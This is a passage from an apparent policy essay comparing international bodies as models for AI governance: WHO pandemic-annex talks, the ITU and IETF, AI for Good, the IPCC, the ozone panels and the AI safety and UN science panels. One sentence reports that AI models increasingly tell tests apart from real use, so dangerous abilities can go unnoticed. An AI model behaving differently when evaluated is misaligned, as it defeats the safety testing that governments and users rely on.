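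*Sovereign Control Over Pathogen Information* (Patnaik, 2026) describes the central dispute, which is over who controls genetic data. A manufacturer can design some vaccines from a published sequence without receiving a sample. If anyone can download the sequence anonymously, the WHO may have no way of knowing who used it or who owes benefits.

The Africa Group proposes a "federated model" to prevent this. Samples and data would stay with countries or regional centres, according to *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026). To access them, a manufacturer would have to sign a data agreement with the centre and a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO. Algeria, speaking for the group, rejected a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience".

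The EU has proposed a hybrid model. Buder explains that both models include binding contracts, a laboratory network and existing databases. They differ on where data would be kept, the terms on which others could use it, and when users would begin to owe benefits. Governments also disagree about whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or only minimum terms, from which the WHO would negotiate with each manufacturer. By December 2025, more than 80 states had submitted their own draft contracts.

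Relations between the two sides are poor in public, though delegates have described the meetings as calm. The EU's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, warned in September that ideological polarisation could derail the agreement (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*). When talks resumed on 14 September, nearly every regional bloc that spoke brought up contracts (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*).

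The bargaining has had mixed effects on the technical text. Ramakrishnan describes a dispute over whether the definition of a "pathogen with pandemic potential" should be open-ended or complete. Many developing countries want a complete definition because the definition determines which samples they must share and which benefits they can expect. Governments have provisionally agreed to use both a list of known pathogens and a set of criteria for new ones. The dispute over benefits has given diplomats a reason to define the hazard precisely.

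Bargaining over pathogens and vaccines also gave delegates a reason to cover fewer hazards. Some rich countries wanted access to pathogens that cause serious outbreaks short of a pandemic, but would not promise vaccines at that stage. Delegates from both rich and poor countries then began to suggest a narrow list of pathogens, at least at first.

### Facilitators and closed sessions

Nearly 200 delegations cannot easily draft a text together, so they left the main drafts to a Bureau of six officials, one from each WHO region, who had help from WHO staff. Member states then worked on the drafts in a group that met in private but was open to all of them.

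According to *INB process*, a WHO page about the talks, the drafting group held informal meetings in September 2023 on individual articles, including those on surveillance and animal diseases. Facilitators led these meetings and reported to the full group. Under rules described in Knowledge Ecology International's *WHO pandemic treaty* (2023), the Bureau could share a government's written comments with everyone in the drafting group. Unlike in the Copenhagen drafting group, a few people could therefore prepare the wording without hiding it from the states that had to accept it.

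Negotiators marked agreed passages in green and nearly agreed passages in yellow. But they worked on the principle that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed", so a green clause on laboratories had no effect while a clause on vaccines remained open. When members failed to reach consensus by their 2024 deadline, they had to extend the talks despite having agreed on parts of the text.

In February 2025 the Bureau proposed wording for the provisions still in dispute. Its proposals remained in the version shown on screen at 1:57 a.m. on 16 April, the night the negotiators reached agreement (WHO, 2025). This small group clearly helped to finish the text, but it had more success with wording than with the underlying dispute, which the negotiators postponed by moving the details of benefit-sharing to the annex.

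The working group on the annex uses similar methods. For a week of informal meetings in October 2026, it asked WHO staff for papers on laboratories and databases and planned a separate discussion with laboratories. The meetings were meant to produce draft wording for the formal session in November. The meetings let governments use technical advice while keeping the power to reject the result.

### The same states with a narrower task

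The International Health Regulations, the binding rules under which countries detect outbreaks and report them to the WHO, are a useful comparison. From late 2022, almost the same states negotiated changes to the regulations in a separate working group while also negotiating the pandemic agreement. They adopted the changes by consensus on 1 June 2024, but at the same assembly they gave themselves up to another year to finish the agreement.

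The amendments created a formal alert level, the "pandemic emergency", above the existing public health emergency of international concern. Countries also agreed to name national authorities to coordinate the regulations and to set up a committee to help carry them out. The changes took effect in September 2025 for most countries. The pandemic agreement, which is still unfinished, uses the new alert level to determine when manufacturers owe vaccines to the WHO.

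The size of the membership cannot by itself explain why the agreement took longer, since membership was almost identical in both negotiations. The agreement's scope is a better explanation, because it covers vaccine production, technology transfer, research contracts and supply chains as well as outbreak control, and negotiators could delay one subject to gain something on another.

Scope probably had a smaller effect than the comparison suggests. Diplomats working on the regulations were amending an existing text from 2005, and they could leave the dispute over samples and vaccines to the other negotiation. Their text also included some equity provisions, such as a mechanism for coordinating finance. Amendments to the regulations bind every country that does not reject them in time, while the agreement will bind only countries that ratify it. Even this easier legal route does not guarantee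 that an important country will take part, as the United States showed when it rejected the amendments in July 2025.

Linkage can make a familiar duty, such as reporting, harder to accept. Under the regulations, countries have long had to notify the WHO of a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. In the annex talks, many developed countries want notification within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. Ramakrishnan reports that the EU wants to stop countries from withholding such a discovery on the grounds that it poses no active risk. Other countries reply that they may find a new pathogen in a remote place where it threatens nobody, and want to assess it before reporting it.

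The proposed deadline covers more cases and starts earlier, which would be reason enough for governments to object. They have another reason to resist it because notification would be the first step towards handing over something valuable. An AI forum could avoid this second problem by first agreeing on a duty to report serious incidents, then bargaining separately over access to computing power. Poorer countries might refuse, because their reports would be one of the few things they could offer in exchange for that access.

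## The International Telecommunication Union

The ITU coordinates the world's radio frequencies and satellite orbits, and publishes standards for telecommunication networks. Although it has 194 member states, they have agreed on exact technical limits for decades. Some of its rules on radio interference specify power to a fraction of a milliwatt, which shows that a large membership does not always make texts vague.

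The member states meet every four years at a plenipotentiary conference, which elects the ITU's leaders and decides what the organisation may work on. Three sectors sit below it, for radio, standards and development, and each has its own large conference. ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026) reports that the rest of the membership consists of over 1,000 companies, universities, civil society groups and other organisations. These members pay to join a sector, where they can propose and draft texts, but only states can vote at a treaty conference.

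Study groups do most of the drafting, and each divides its work into numbered "Questions". The standards they produce are voluntary unless a country writes them into its own law. For most technical standards, members have four weeks to comment once a study group considers a draft ready. If the drafters cannot settle the comments, the draft goes to a meeting. At least two member states must oppose the draft there to block it, so a lone objector has less power than at a climate conference. Standards that affect regulation go through a slower procedure that gives governments more control.

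### 5G and weather satellites

Water vapour gives off faint microwaves at around 23.8 gigahertz, and weather satellites measure them to help forecasters. Mobile phone companies wanted to use frequencies just above these, from 24.25 to 27.5 gigahertz, for 5G. Every transmitter leaks a little power into neighbouring frequencies, and a satellite cannot distinguish that leakage from water vapour. The ITU took four years to decide how much leakage to allow:

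1. In November 2015, the World Radiocommunication Conference put new 5G frequencies on the agenda of its next meeting.
2. A temporary group of engineers modelled how much interference large numbers of 5G transmitters would cause.
3. Regional groups of states worked out common positions.
4. In February 2019, a preparatory meeting turned the studies into a report with a set of options.
5. That autumn, delegates from more than 160 states met in Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt, and wrote the limits into the Radio Regulations, which are a binding treaty.

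Engineers state the limits in decibels relative to one watt, measured across 200 megahertz of the satellites' band. A limit of *L* decibels allows 10^(*L*/10) watts. The journal *Nature* reported the main positions on base stations in November 2019.

| Position | Limit (decibels) | Leakage allowed (milliwatts) |
|---|---|---|
| US domestic rule | −20 | 10 |
| Agreed for stations in use before September 2027 | −33 | 0.5 |
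| Agreed for later stations | −39 | 0.13 |
| European regulators | −42 | 0.06 |
| World Meteorological Organization | −55 | 0.003 |

The delegates could be this precise because they shared a unit of measurement, answered a narrow question that an earlier conference had set, and could choose between options that engineers had already studied. Countries can also exempt themselves from a particular allocation by adding their names to a footnote in the frequency tables, so one reluctant government need not hold up the rest. This is close to Gilligan's solution of letting members make different promises.

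Most countries also gain by following the radio rules. A phone company that ignores them suffers interference itself, and phones cost less when many countries use the same frequencies. By contrast, an AI developer that skips a safety test may get ahead of its competitors.

The leakage dispute was less favourable to cooperation, because phone companies would save money while forecasters bore the harm. The limit for later stations allows about 40 times as much leakage as the meteorologists wanted. A forum of 194 states can evidently agree on a precise limit, but that limit may still be too weak. A smaller forum probably would not have been stricter, because the United States took the most permissive position and any small group of major powers would include it. American weather and space officials had warned against their own government's rule.

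### The split in Dubai

In December 2012, governments met in Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 treaty on how telephone companies in different countries connect their networks and share the revenue. Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign the new version, 89 signed and 55 did not.

Russia, China and several Arab states had wanted the treaty to deal with the internet, which the United States and its allies opposed. The final text fell well short of the most ambitious proposals, but it included articles on network security and bulk unsolicited messages, which opponents feared governments would use to justify controls on content. A non-binding resolution attached to the treaty invited governments to discuss internet policy within the ITU. The chair had tested support for the resolution late at night by asking delegates to raise their nameplates, and opponents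 later complained that this was effectively a vote.

The next day, Iran called for a formal vote on an African proposal to recognise states' right of access to international telecommunication services. It passed by 77 votes to 33, with 8 abstentions. The American delegation then announced that it would not sign the treaty, and others followed.

The conference's scope explains this split much better than the size of its membership. Earlier the same year, about 150 ITU members had revised the Radio Regulations in Geneva without such a split. Both were ITU conferences with similar members, but the radio conference dealt with frequencies, which everyone agreed were the ITU's business, while governments in Dubai were arguing over whether the ITU should have any role in the internet.

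The membership still affected the outcome, because the 55 alone would have left the internet out of the treaty, while the 89 alone would have kept it in. The split was not simply between rich and poor countries, since India and Kenya were among those that did not sign, while South Korea and Singapore did.

The Dubai conference also shows the risk of trying to solve the climate conferences' problems by voting. The majority got the text it wanted, but the United States, Japan and most of the EU, whose companies ran much of the internet, did not sign. An AI forum that outvoted the United States on frontier models would have the same difficulty.

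The argument has continued ever since. CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance* reports that two days before the ITU's 2026 plenipotentiary conference, African countries proposed changing how the organisation reviews the telecommunication regulations. In its *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026), the Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the open internet, opposes extending the ITU's mandate into areas that engineers, companies and civil society already manage with governments.

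### Who turns up to write standards

In December 2019, the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese companies including ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. Human rights lawyers objected that some drafts went beyond technical specifications and into policy on how to use the cameras. *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) states that many developing countries have since adopted the surveillance standards these companies helped to shape. A country without its own standards experts has good reason to adopt a text that carries a UN agency's name.

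The name "International Telecommunication Union" suggests wider involvement than there usually is. Study Group 21, which covers multimedia and cable television, also does much of the ITU's work on AI. Its first meeting, in January 2025, drew 499 participants from 39 countries, according to ITU's *Executive summary* (2025). Its July 2026 meeting drew 509 participants from only 35 countries (ITU, 2026), so at least 159 of the 194 member states sent nobody. Those states can still comment on drafts online, but only if someone in their ministries reads them.

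Noah Luo, an engineer at the Chinese company Huawei, chaired both meetings. Documents from the group's May 2026 work, in ITU's *Executive summary* (2026), list editors from China Telecom, China's state electricity grid and a research academy under the Chinese industry ministry. This breaks no rules, and other companies could send more engineers. The problem is that a standard written by a much smaller group can still have the authority of a universal forum.

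Countries stay away partly because of the cost. When the ITU's Council discussed where to hold the 2027 radio conference, China proposed Shanghai and offered to help pay for the least developed countries to attend, according to Access Partnership's *Takeaways from ITU Council Meeting 2025*. The United States made a rival proposal. Travel funding lets more countries attend, but a delegate who comes once every four years will struggle against a company whose engineers have worked on the subject throughout.

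China's numbers have not always been enough to get its proposals adopted. In September 2019, Huawei, two Chinese phone companies and the Chinese industry ministry proposed that the ITU develop "New IP", a replacement for the internet's basic system for addressing and delivering data. They argued that future uses, such as remote surgery, would need guaranteed delivery times that the existing internet could not offer. Critics feared the design would make it easier for governments to cut off users or websites.

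European governments, network operators and internet standards engineers objected. The engineers replied that they could improve the existing protocols, and that a second, incompatible system would make it harder for networks to communicate. The proposal never won enough support in the study groups, and the ITU's 2022 standardization assembly did not adopt it. The broad membership helped because opponents had the standing to object. They also had the staff to contest such a prominent proposal, though less prominent drafts get much less scrutiny.

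### The Internet Engineering Task Force

The engineers who answered Huawei came from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops most of the internet's core standards. The IETF has no members and no seats for states. Anyone can join a mailing list, propose a draft and comment on other people's drafts, and participants are supposed to speak as individuals even when their employers pay for their time.

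Under the IETF's "rough consensus", a working group can proceed even if some people remain unhappy, as long as its chair decides that the group has properly considered each technical objection. Pete Resnick explains in his 2014 guide that a hundred people repeating an objection the group has already answered cannot block a draft, but one person who points out a serious, unanswered flaw should hold it up. At least in principle, the number of participants matters less than the quality of their arguments. The chair can judge wrongly, and participants can appeal the decision.

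| | ITU study group | IETF working group |
|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | States and paying members | Anyone |
| What stops a draft | Usually opposition from at least two states | An unanswered technical objection, in the chair's judgement |
| Why people use the standard | Official status, and some countries write it into law | Products need to work together |

The IETF is open but not representative. Engineers from large equipment makers such as Cisco and Huawei write many of its drafts, and few participants come from Africa. But it shows that a body can admit an unlimited number of people without giving each one a veto. At the ITU's 2022 plenipotentiary conference, members recognised the importance of cooperating with the IETF on internet networks, according to the American business association USCIB.

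An AI testing body could copy the IETF's working methods more easily than its influence. Companies follow internet standards because a device that ignores them cannot connect to other devices. A dangerous model still works without passing a safety test, so governments or customers would have to require one.

### Focus groups and AI for health

The ITU admits outsiders through focus groups, temporary bodies that a study group can set up to work on a single subject by a deadline. Anyone from an ITU member state can join without paying for membership. A focus group can publish reports and draft specifications, but it can't adopt a standard. It passes its results to the parent study group, whose members decide whether to use them.

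The ITU and the WHO created a focus group on AI for health in July 2018, chaired by Thomas Wiegand, a German engineer known for work on video compression. Doctors, software developers and regulators formed more than 20 topic groups on subjects such as tuberculosis, skin disease, falls among older people and snakebite. Each group tried to define the medical task, the data needed for a fair test and how to score performance.

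The group's main technical idea was to keep the test data secret. A developer would submit a diagnostic model to an independent platform, which would run it on cases the model had never seen and report how often it was right. Developers could not train on the answers, and hospitals could compare products on the same patients. A government would need much the same method to test whether a model can help with a cyberattack.

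By the time the group finished in 2023, it had produced guidance on data, evaluation and clinical trials, along with prototype software for running the tests. The WHO published its report on regulating medical AI that October. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) lists a successor, the Global Initiative on AI for Health, among several efforts to prepare for standards. The guidance was more successful than the testing platform, which never became a routine step in approving medical AI. Collecting good test data for dozens of diseases is expensive, and the volunteers could not require anyone to submit a model.

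Open admission probably widened the range of problems. Snakebite mainly harms rural people in the tropics, and a group of regulators from rich countries might not have chosen it. However, researchers at the University of Geneva led the snakebite work, so the subject did not depend on a tropical government being a member.

### AI for Good and its commission

The ITU's best-known AI forum is AI for Good, a summit it has run since 2017. The summit has always focused on useful applications. More than 11,000 people from 169 countries attended in 2025, and more than 12,000 from 177 countries in 2026, though both figures include a neighbouring ITU conference on digital development.

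Its day on governance appears to have grown much faster. Digital Watch's *Opening address of the co-chairs of the AI Governance Dialogue* (2025) gives 1,500 participants in 2024 and over 9,000 in 2025, with 76% from developing countries. The second figure seems to cover everyone in the building, so the real increase was smaller. The organisers invited 220 experts and policymakers, rather than all the participants, to work out recommendations over lunch.

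The results were still broad. The *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025) sets out ten themes, one covering standards and safety tools and another covering computing power and large models. It calls for "robust risk assessments" but doesn't specify any hazards, a deadline or who should carry them out, although one of the co-chairs had promised "deep dives into frontier risks" that morning. The co-chairs did not have to satisfy the governments of 170 countries, so a veto cannot explain the vagueness. A more likely reason is that they had one day and a long list of subjects.

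In 2026, the UN's own dialogue opened in the same week and the same building as AI for Good. Capelouto reports that the leaders of American frontier AI companies stayed away from AI for Good, though Microsoft, Google and Meta were well represented, while Chinese officials and executives came in large numbers. A floor below the main stage, a Chinese-led group of governments met to hear how open-source Chinese models could help their economies. Although the summit was open to everyone, some of the more important discussions took place in a small meeting with a separate guest list.

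The ITU also launched a small body at the summit, the AI for Good Global Commission. It has 44 founding members, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *President Paul Kagame named co-chair of new global commission on AI*. Kagame, Rwanda's president, co-chairs it with Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce. Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026) describes it as an attempt to connect the executives building advanced AI with political leaders. Its members include Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, according to Carey's *Salesforce CEO Co-Chairs Global AI Commission* (2026).

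The commission's membership is close to what supporters of small forums want, since it includes people who could change how companies sell chips and release models. But at their first meeting, on 8 July, the commissioners called for action on trust, fair access and practical uses of AI. They plan to meet once a year. The *AI for Good Commission Strategic Overview* models the commission on an earlier ITU and UNESCO body that promoted investment in broadband. Like the G7, the commission is small but has a wide scope.

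### Benchmarks without dangers

Study Group 21's work on AI is much more technical. The group has produced more than 150 AI-related standards, and most of its current AI work falls under Question 5. According to CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models*, one standard the ITU approved in December 2025 sets out criteria and procedures for assessing foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as chatbots. The group also has drafts on testing robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world.

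Another draft, ITU's *Assessment criteria for artificial intelligence agents*, would give testers a consistent way to measure what AI agents can do and how well they perform tasks. Its two supporting members are the Chinese companies Baidu and China Mobile, and the group expects to finish it in January 2028. If the length of tasks that agents can handle keeps growing at the rate the UN's scientific panel reports, it will by then be about four to nine times what it is in December 2026.

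These standards measure quality. RCC's *Benchmarks and AI Testing* (2026) reports that the risks discussed at an ITU seminar on AI testing in July 2026 were models that degrade and lose performance over time. Those risks matter to a hospital or a phone network, but checking for them could miss a model that helps someone make a pathogen, because that model may be performing very well. Ministers in Seoul had described that danger in enough detail for a laboratory to start designing a test. This part of the ITU has the procedures for turning such a test into a standard, but it has not yet used them for this danger.

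Other parts of the ITU are closer to safety. Study Group 17, which deals with security, is drafting standards on threats to AI agents and on verifying their identity. The ITU and two other standards organisations have published papers on standards for detecting deepfakes. During the 2026 summit, the ITU announced that a focus group on AI agents will work on digital identity and on keeping agents' behaviour accountable. At the UN dialogue that same week, Costa Rica's minister had asked for ways to verify agents' identities, and engineers can now work on these without first getting 193 governments to agree.

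### The Doha conference

The ITU's role in AI depends on *Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2022), which its members adopted after proposals from North America and Europe. The resolution ties the work to telecommunications. It covers using AI to make networks more efficient and building networks that can support AI. Testing frontier models for severe dangers fits awkwardly into that mandate.

Six proposals to amend the resolution went to the plenipotentiary conference that opened in Doha on 9 November 2026. In CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, the telecommunications consultant Anthony Rutkowski calls five of them modest. The sixth came from the United States, which had helped write the original resolution. It would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", removed references to shared concerns and barred the ITU from work supporting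 AI governance, regulation or ethics. President Trump had announced the new name in September, when he also called international control of AI a "globalist scheme", according to CNA's *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026).

*Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reports that delegates agreed to promote the secure and interoperable use of AI, support international AI standards and help developing countries build skills. The ITU's public account still uses "artificial intelligence", which suggests that the renaming failed, but it does not show what happened to the proposed ban. Only authorised users can access the provisional text, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*.

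Of the 179 states that attended, 158 (88%) signed the conference's Final Acts. In Dubai, only 62% signed, although fewer states took part. The other 21 states did not necessarily object, because delegations sometimes leave early or lack formal authority to sign.

A ban on governance work would still have let engineers write benchmarks, but would have stopped the ITU from deciding which scores should cause alarm.

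## Scientific panels attached to large forums

Before a forum can decide which test results should cause alarm, someone has to work out what the results mean. Many large forums leave this to a scientific panel, whose experts do not negotiate the forum's decisions. The hope is that 190 governments can then argue about policy without also having to settle the science.

People disagree about how much control governments should have over such a panel. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that governments are more likely to accept findings they helped to write, but that their involvement slows the work and may weaken the conclusions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the Montreal Protocol's assessment panels on the ozone layer and two AI panels have handled this problem in different ways. One of the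 AI panels produces a series of reports that began at the Bletchley summit and continues with *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The other, the UN's panel of 40 experts, published its first findings in July 2026 in the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026).

| Panel | Who appoints the experts | Who sets the questions | Who approves the text | Does it recommend policy? |
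|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | An elected bureau, mostly from governments' nominees | Governments, by approving each report's outline | Governments, line by line for the summary | No |
| Montreal Protocol panels | Governments choose the leaders, who recruit many of the others | Governments, through regular reviews and special requests | The experts | It offers options, and advises on requests for exemptions |
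| International AI Safety Report | Britain chose the chair, who leads the writers | The Bletchley summit set the subject, and the writers choose the focus | The chair and writers | No |
| UN AI panel | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The General Assembly set the subject, and the panel chooses the topics | The panel, by broad consensus | No |

### Line-by-line approval at the IPCC

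The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988. Its three working groups cover the physical science, the effects of climate change, and mitigation (ways of cutting emissions). Each group writes a report that can exceed a thousand pages, along with a much shorter summary for policymakers.

Governments approve the outline of each report and nominate possible authors. The authors write several drafts, which outside experts and governments review. Delegates then meet the lead authors for about a week to go through the summary. Each sentence appears on a screen, delegates propose changes, and the sentence stands only when nobody objects. The authors can reject wording that contradicts their chapters, so a government can remove a finding more easily than falsify one. Governments accept the chapters as a whole, without editing them line by line.

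In April 2014 delegates met in Berlin to approve the summary on mitigation. The authors had drafted figures that grouped countries by the World Bank's income categories. The figures showed that emissions from upper-middle-income countries, which include China and Brazil, had grown quickly and by 2010 were close to those of high-income countries.

Several developing countries objected to figures that grouped countries differently from the 1992 climate convention, which puts heavier duties on a list of countries that were industrialised at the time. The Paris conference was only 20 months away, and the figures could have become an argument for giving fast-growing economies new duties. Delegates removed them from the summary, along with related text. Robert Stavins, an economist who had helped to lead the work on international cooperation, wrote afterwards that delegates had also cut almost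 three quarters of the section on that subject. He pointed out that many of them were also climate negotiators, so they were editing evidence that others might use against them.

A minister who read only the summary would learn that world emissions grew by 2.2% a year between 2000 and 2010, up from 1.3% a year over the previous three decades, but not which income groups were responsible. Researchers could still find the breakdown by income group in the full report and its longer technical summary. In return for the cuts, every government accepted the global numbers, which made it awkward to dispute them in Paris.

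The authors disagreed about how much this mattered. Three of them, Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha, argued in *Science* that the way scientists present such data has political implications. Grouping countries by current income, for example, draws attention to China's recent growth, while grouping them by past emissions draws attention to Europe and the United States. On this view, governments were disputing a political choice that the authors had made for them.

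A smaller membership would probably not have saved the figures, because the large emerging economies would belong to any forum of major emitters. Approval also does not bind a government for long. Several governments approved the summary of the report on 1.5°C of warming but refused to welcome the report two months later, and in January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the IPCC.

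Governments also decide when the IPCC's reports are due, and they have been arguing about the schedule for the next ones. The EU and many small island states want them finished in time for a review of climate progress that ends in 2028. India, China, Saudi Arabia and others have resisted that deadline, partly arguing that it would leave researchers in developing countries too little time to contribute. Four meetings between January 2024 and October 2025 ended without an agreed timetable.

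An IPCC cycle takes six or seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. An AI panel that worked at that pace would describe systems no longer in use.

### How the ozone panels led to stricter rules

The Montreal Protocol gives its experts more freedom, because governments choose the questions they study but do not edit their reports. The 1987 treaty controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its members must review the controls at least every four years, using reports from panels on atmospheric science, the effects of ozone loss, and the technology and cost of substitutes.

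The panels' first reports led to stricter rules within a year:

1. In 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the century.
2. In 1989, the scientific panel reported that this would not be enough. Even if every country complied, the amount of chlorine in the atmosphere, then about 3 parts per billion, would at least double during the following century. Restoring the ozone layer over Antarctica would require an end to emissions of CFCs and several related chemicals.
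3. The technology experts reported the same year that industry could phase out the five CFCs almost completely by 2000.
4. In June 1990, governments meeting in London agreed to end the use of CFCs in industrialised countries by 2000, and brought more chemicals under the treaty.
5. In 1992, they moved the deadline for CFCs forward to 1996.

Neither panel had to tell governments what to do. Once the scientists had shown that halving CFC use would fail and the engineers had shown that a phase-out was feasible, governments mainly had to decide how quickly to act. The treaty also makes it fairly easy to tighten a limit on a chemical it already covers. Members try to reach consensus, but a two-thirds majority can decide if it includes majorities of both developing and industrialised countries. The new limit then binds every member without further ratification.

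Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol on the day it opened for signature. China and India stayed out at first, and a boom in CFC-filled refrigerators in either country could have cancelled out much of the progress elsewhere. The treaty already let developing countries that used little of these chemicals delay each control by ten years. In London, governments added a fund to pay the extra costs of switching to substitutes, with $160 million for the first three years, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

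Developing countries eventually had until 2010 to stop using CFCs, 14 years longer than industrialised countries, but their final target was the same. New members therefore gave existing members no reason to relax their own limits, much as in Gilligan's example of five states. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, so the fund was not the only reason to join. Nordhaus's climate club would rely on a similar penalty.

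AI forums would find this hard to copy. Only a few companies made CFCs, substitutes were on their way, and scientists could compare chemicals by how much ozone a tonne of each would destroy. The ozone fund also paid countries to carry out a specific duty, whereas Secretary-General Guterres, in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene* (a transcript of the opening of the UN dialogue), proposes a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. An AI fund would be a closer equivalent if it paid for countries to test the models they use or to run incident-reporting offices.

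### The International AI Safety Report

The panel that began at Bletchley has the narrower scope of the two AI panels and is more independent of governments. The governments at Bletchley asked for a shared account of the evidence on advanced AI, and Britain chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to lead it. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, provide the secretariat.

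More than 30 people wrote the 2026 International AI Safety Report, with advice from experts nominated by 29 countries, including China, India, Kenya and Rwanda, and by the EU, the OECD and the UN. The United States, which supported the previous edition, did not back this one. The nominees could give only technical feedback, which the writers were free to reject, so a government could object to a paragraph but not remove it. Pouget and colleagues mention one objection printed in the 2024 interim version, in which Ireland's representative called the general tone excessively negative.

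Staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also reviewed the text. Companies have as much reason to soften an assessment of their products as governments do with a chart of their emissions, but their staff too could only comment on the text.

Bengio and colleagues cover eight types of risk:

- AI-generated content used in crime
- influence and manipulation
- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical weapons
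- unreliable systems
- loss of control over AI
- effects on jobs
- harm to people's ability to make their own decisions

The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio and colleagues dropped these subjects partly to concentrate on risks at the frontier, where the evidence is thinnest, and partly because the new UN panel would cover AI's broader effects. This is an unusual argument for broad forums, since creating one body with a wide scope helped another narrow its own.

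The narrower focus allowed more detail. For example, according to the report, several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, according to the report, so a dangerous ability might go unnoticed until after release.

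### The UN's forty experts

The UN panel has members from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied through an open call. The selection took account of expertise, region, gender and each country's level of development, as well as nominations from governments. Guterres proposed 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them to three-year terms in February 2026.

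The United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Under the consensus rule used at climate conferences, the American objection could have blocked the panel.

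Governments had already disagreed about how independent the panel should be. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel and more say in nominating experts, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. The richer countries largely won, which made the panel quicker but left most governments with no part in writing the findings.

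Pouget and colleagues had advised against this design in 2024. They wanted the UN to involve governments closely, as the IPCC does, and to leave a fast technical report on advanced AI to a separate body. They feared that a UN report led only by scientists might dilute the content on risk without gaining the political support that comes from involving every country.

The panel first met in March 2026. It held more than 60 online meetings and one three-day meeting in person, and presented its findings on 1 July. The preliminary report has seven parts:

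- AI science and its likely progress
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- economic effects
- security, technical systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

At the launch, reporters repeatedly asked why the panel had made no recommendations. One asked why it had not proposed an international body to check new models before release. Another pointed out that the IPCC had described climate change for decades without making governments act. According to an automatic UN transcript, Bengio, who also co-chairs this panel, replied that recommendations would politicise the work and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence. He cited the "political wrangling" over the IPCC's summary, and said that deciding what people want was a matter for the UN dialogue. His co-chair,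 the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, said that avoiding prescriptions made the findings usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

Having experts inform policy without prescribing it is a reasonable division of labour, and the ozone panels show that experts can change policy this way. But the comparison with the IPCC's summary is weaker than it sounds, because the IPCC does not prescribe policy either, and governments still fought over a chart in Berlin. Avoiding recommendations may make a panel less of a target, but its text is protected because governments cannot edit it.

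The UN panel did make some recommendations. Its members write that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and describe a UN-based platform as a "promising option" for talks between AI developers, governments and scientists. Both views are defensible, but they are policy judgements, and the second favours the organisation that created the panel.

### Doubts about the panel's independence

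A week after the launch, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel was asking the public to trust it without showing why they should. The article appeared in the online magazine Tech Policy Press. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

Much of their criticism is about money and personal interests. The panel names its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which Tucker and colleagues describe as rooted in technology wealth. It does not say how much each gave or on what conditions, and it does not publish its members' declarations of interests. Tucker and colleagues say this is not evidence that anyone has captured the panel, but they want it to publish the declarations, set up a committee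 on conflicts of interest, and draw its money from a common pool. They also want a firewall between its scientific work and its secretariat, which sits in a UN office with its own policy aims.

In an FAQ published before the article, the United Nations says that members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests, that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and that the UN does not review or approve the findings. This addresses the worry that governments might filter the text, but the FAQ does not list members' disclosures or describe what happens when a member has a conflict.

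Tucker and colleagues also object that the panel hid its disagreements, although its mandate is to document them. The preliminary report states only that it reflects a broad consensus and that no member has to endorse every point. At the launch, Ressa called the findings the "floor" of the panel's concern, because 40 people who have to agree move towards the centre rather than towards the most alarming claim. This resembles the way negotiators weaken a text, although no government took part. A panel can avoid some of this weakening by printing dissents, as the Safety Report did with Ireland's.

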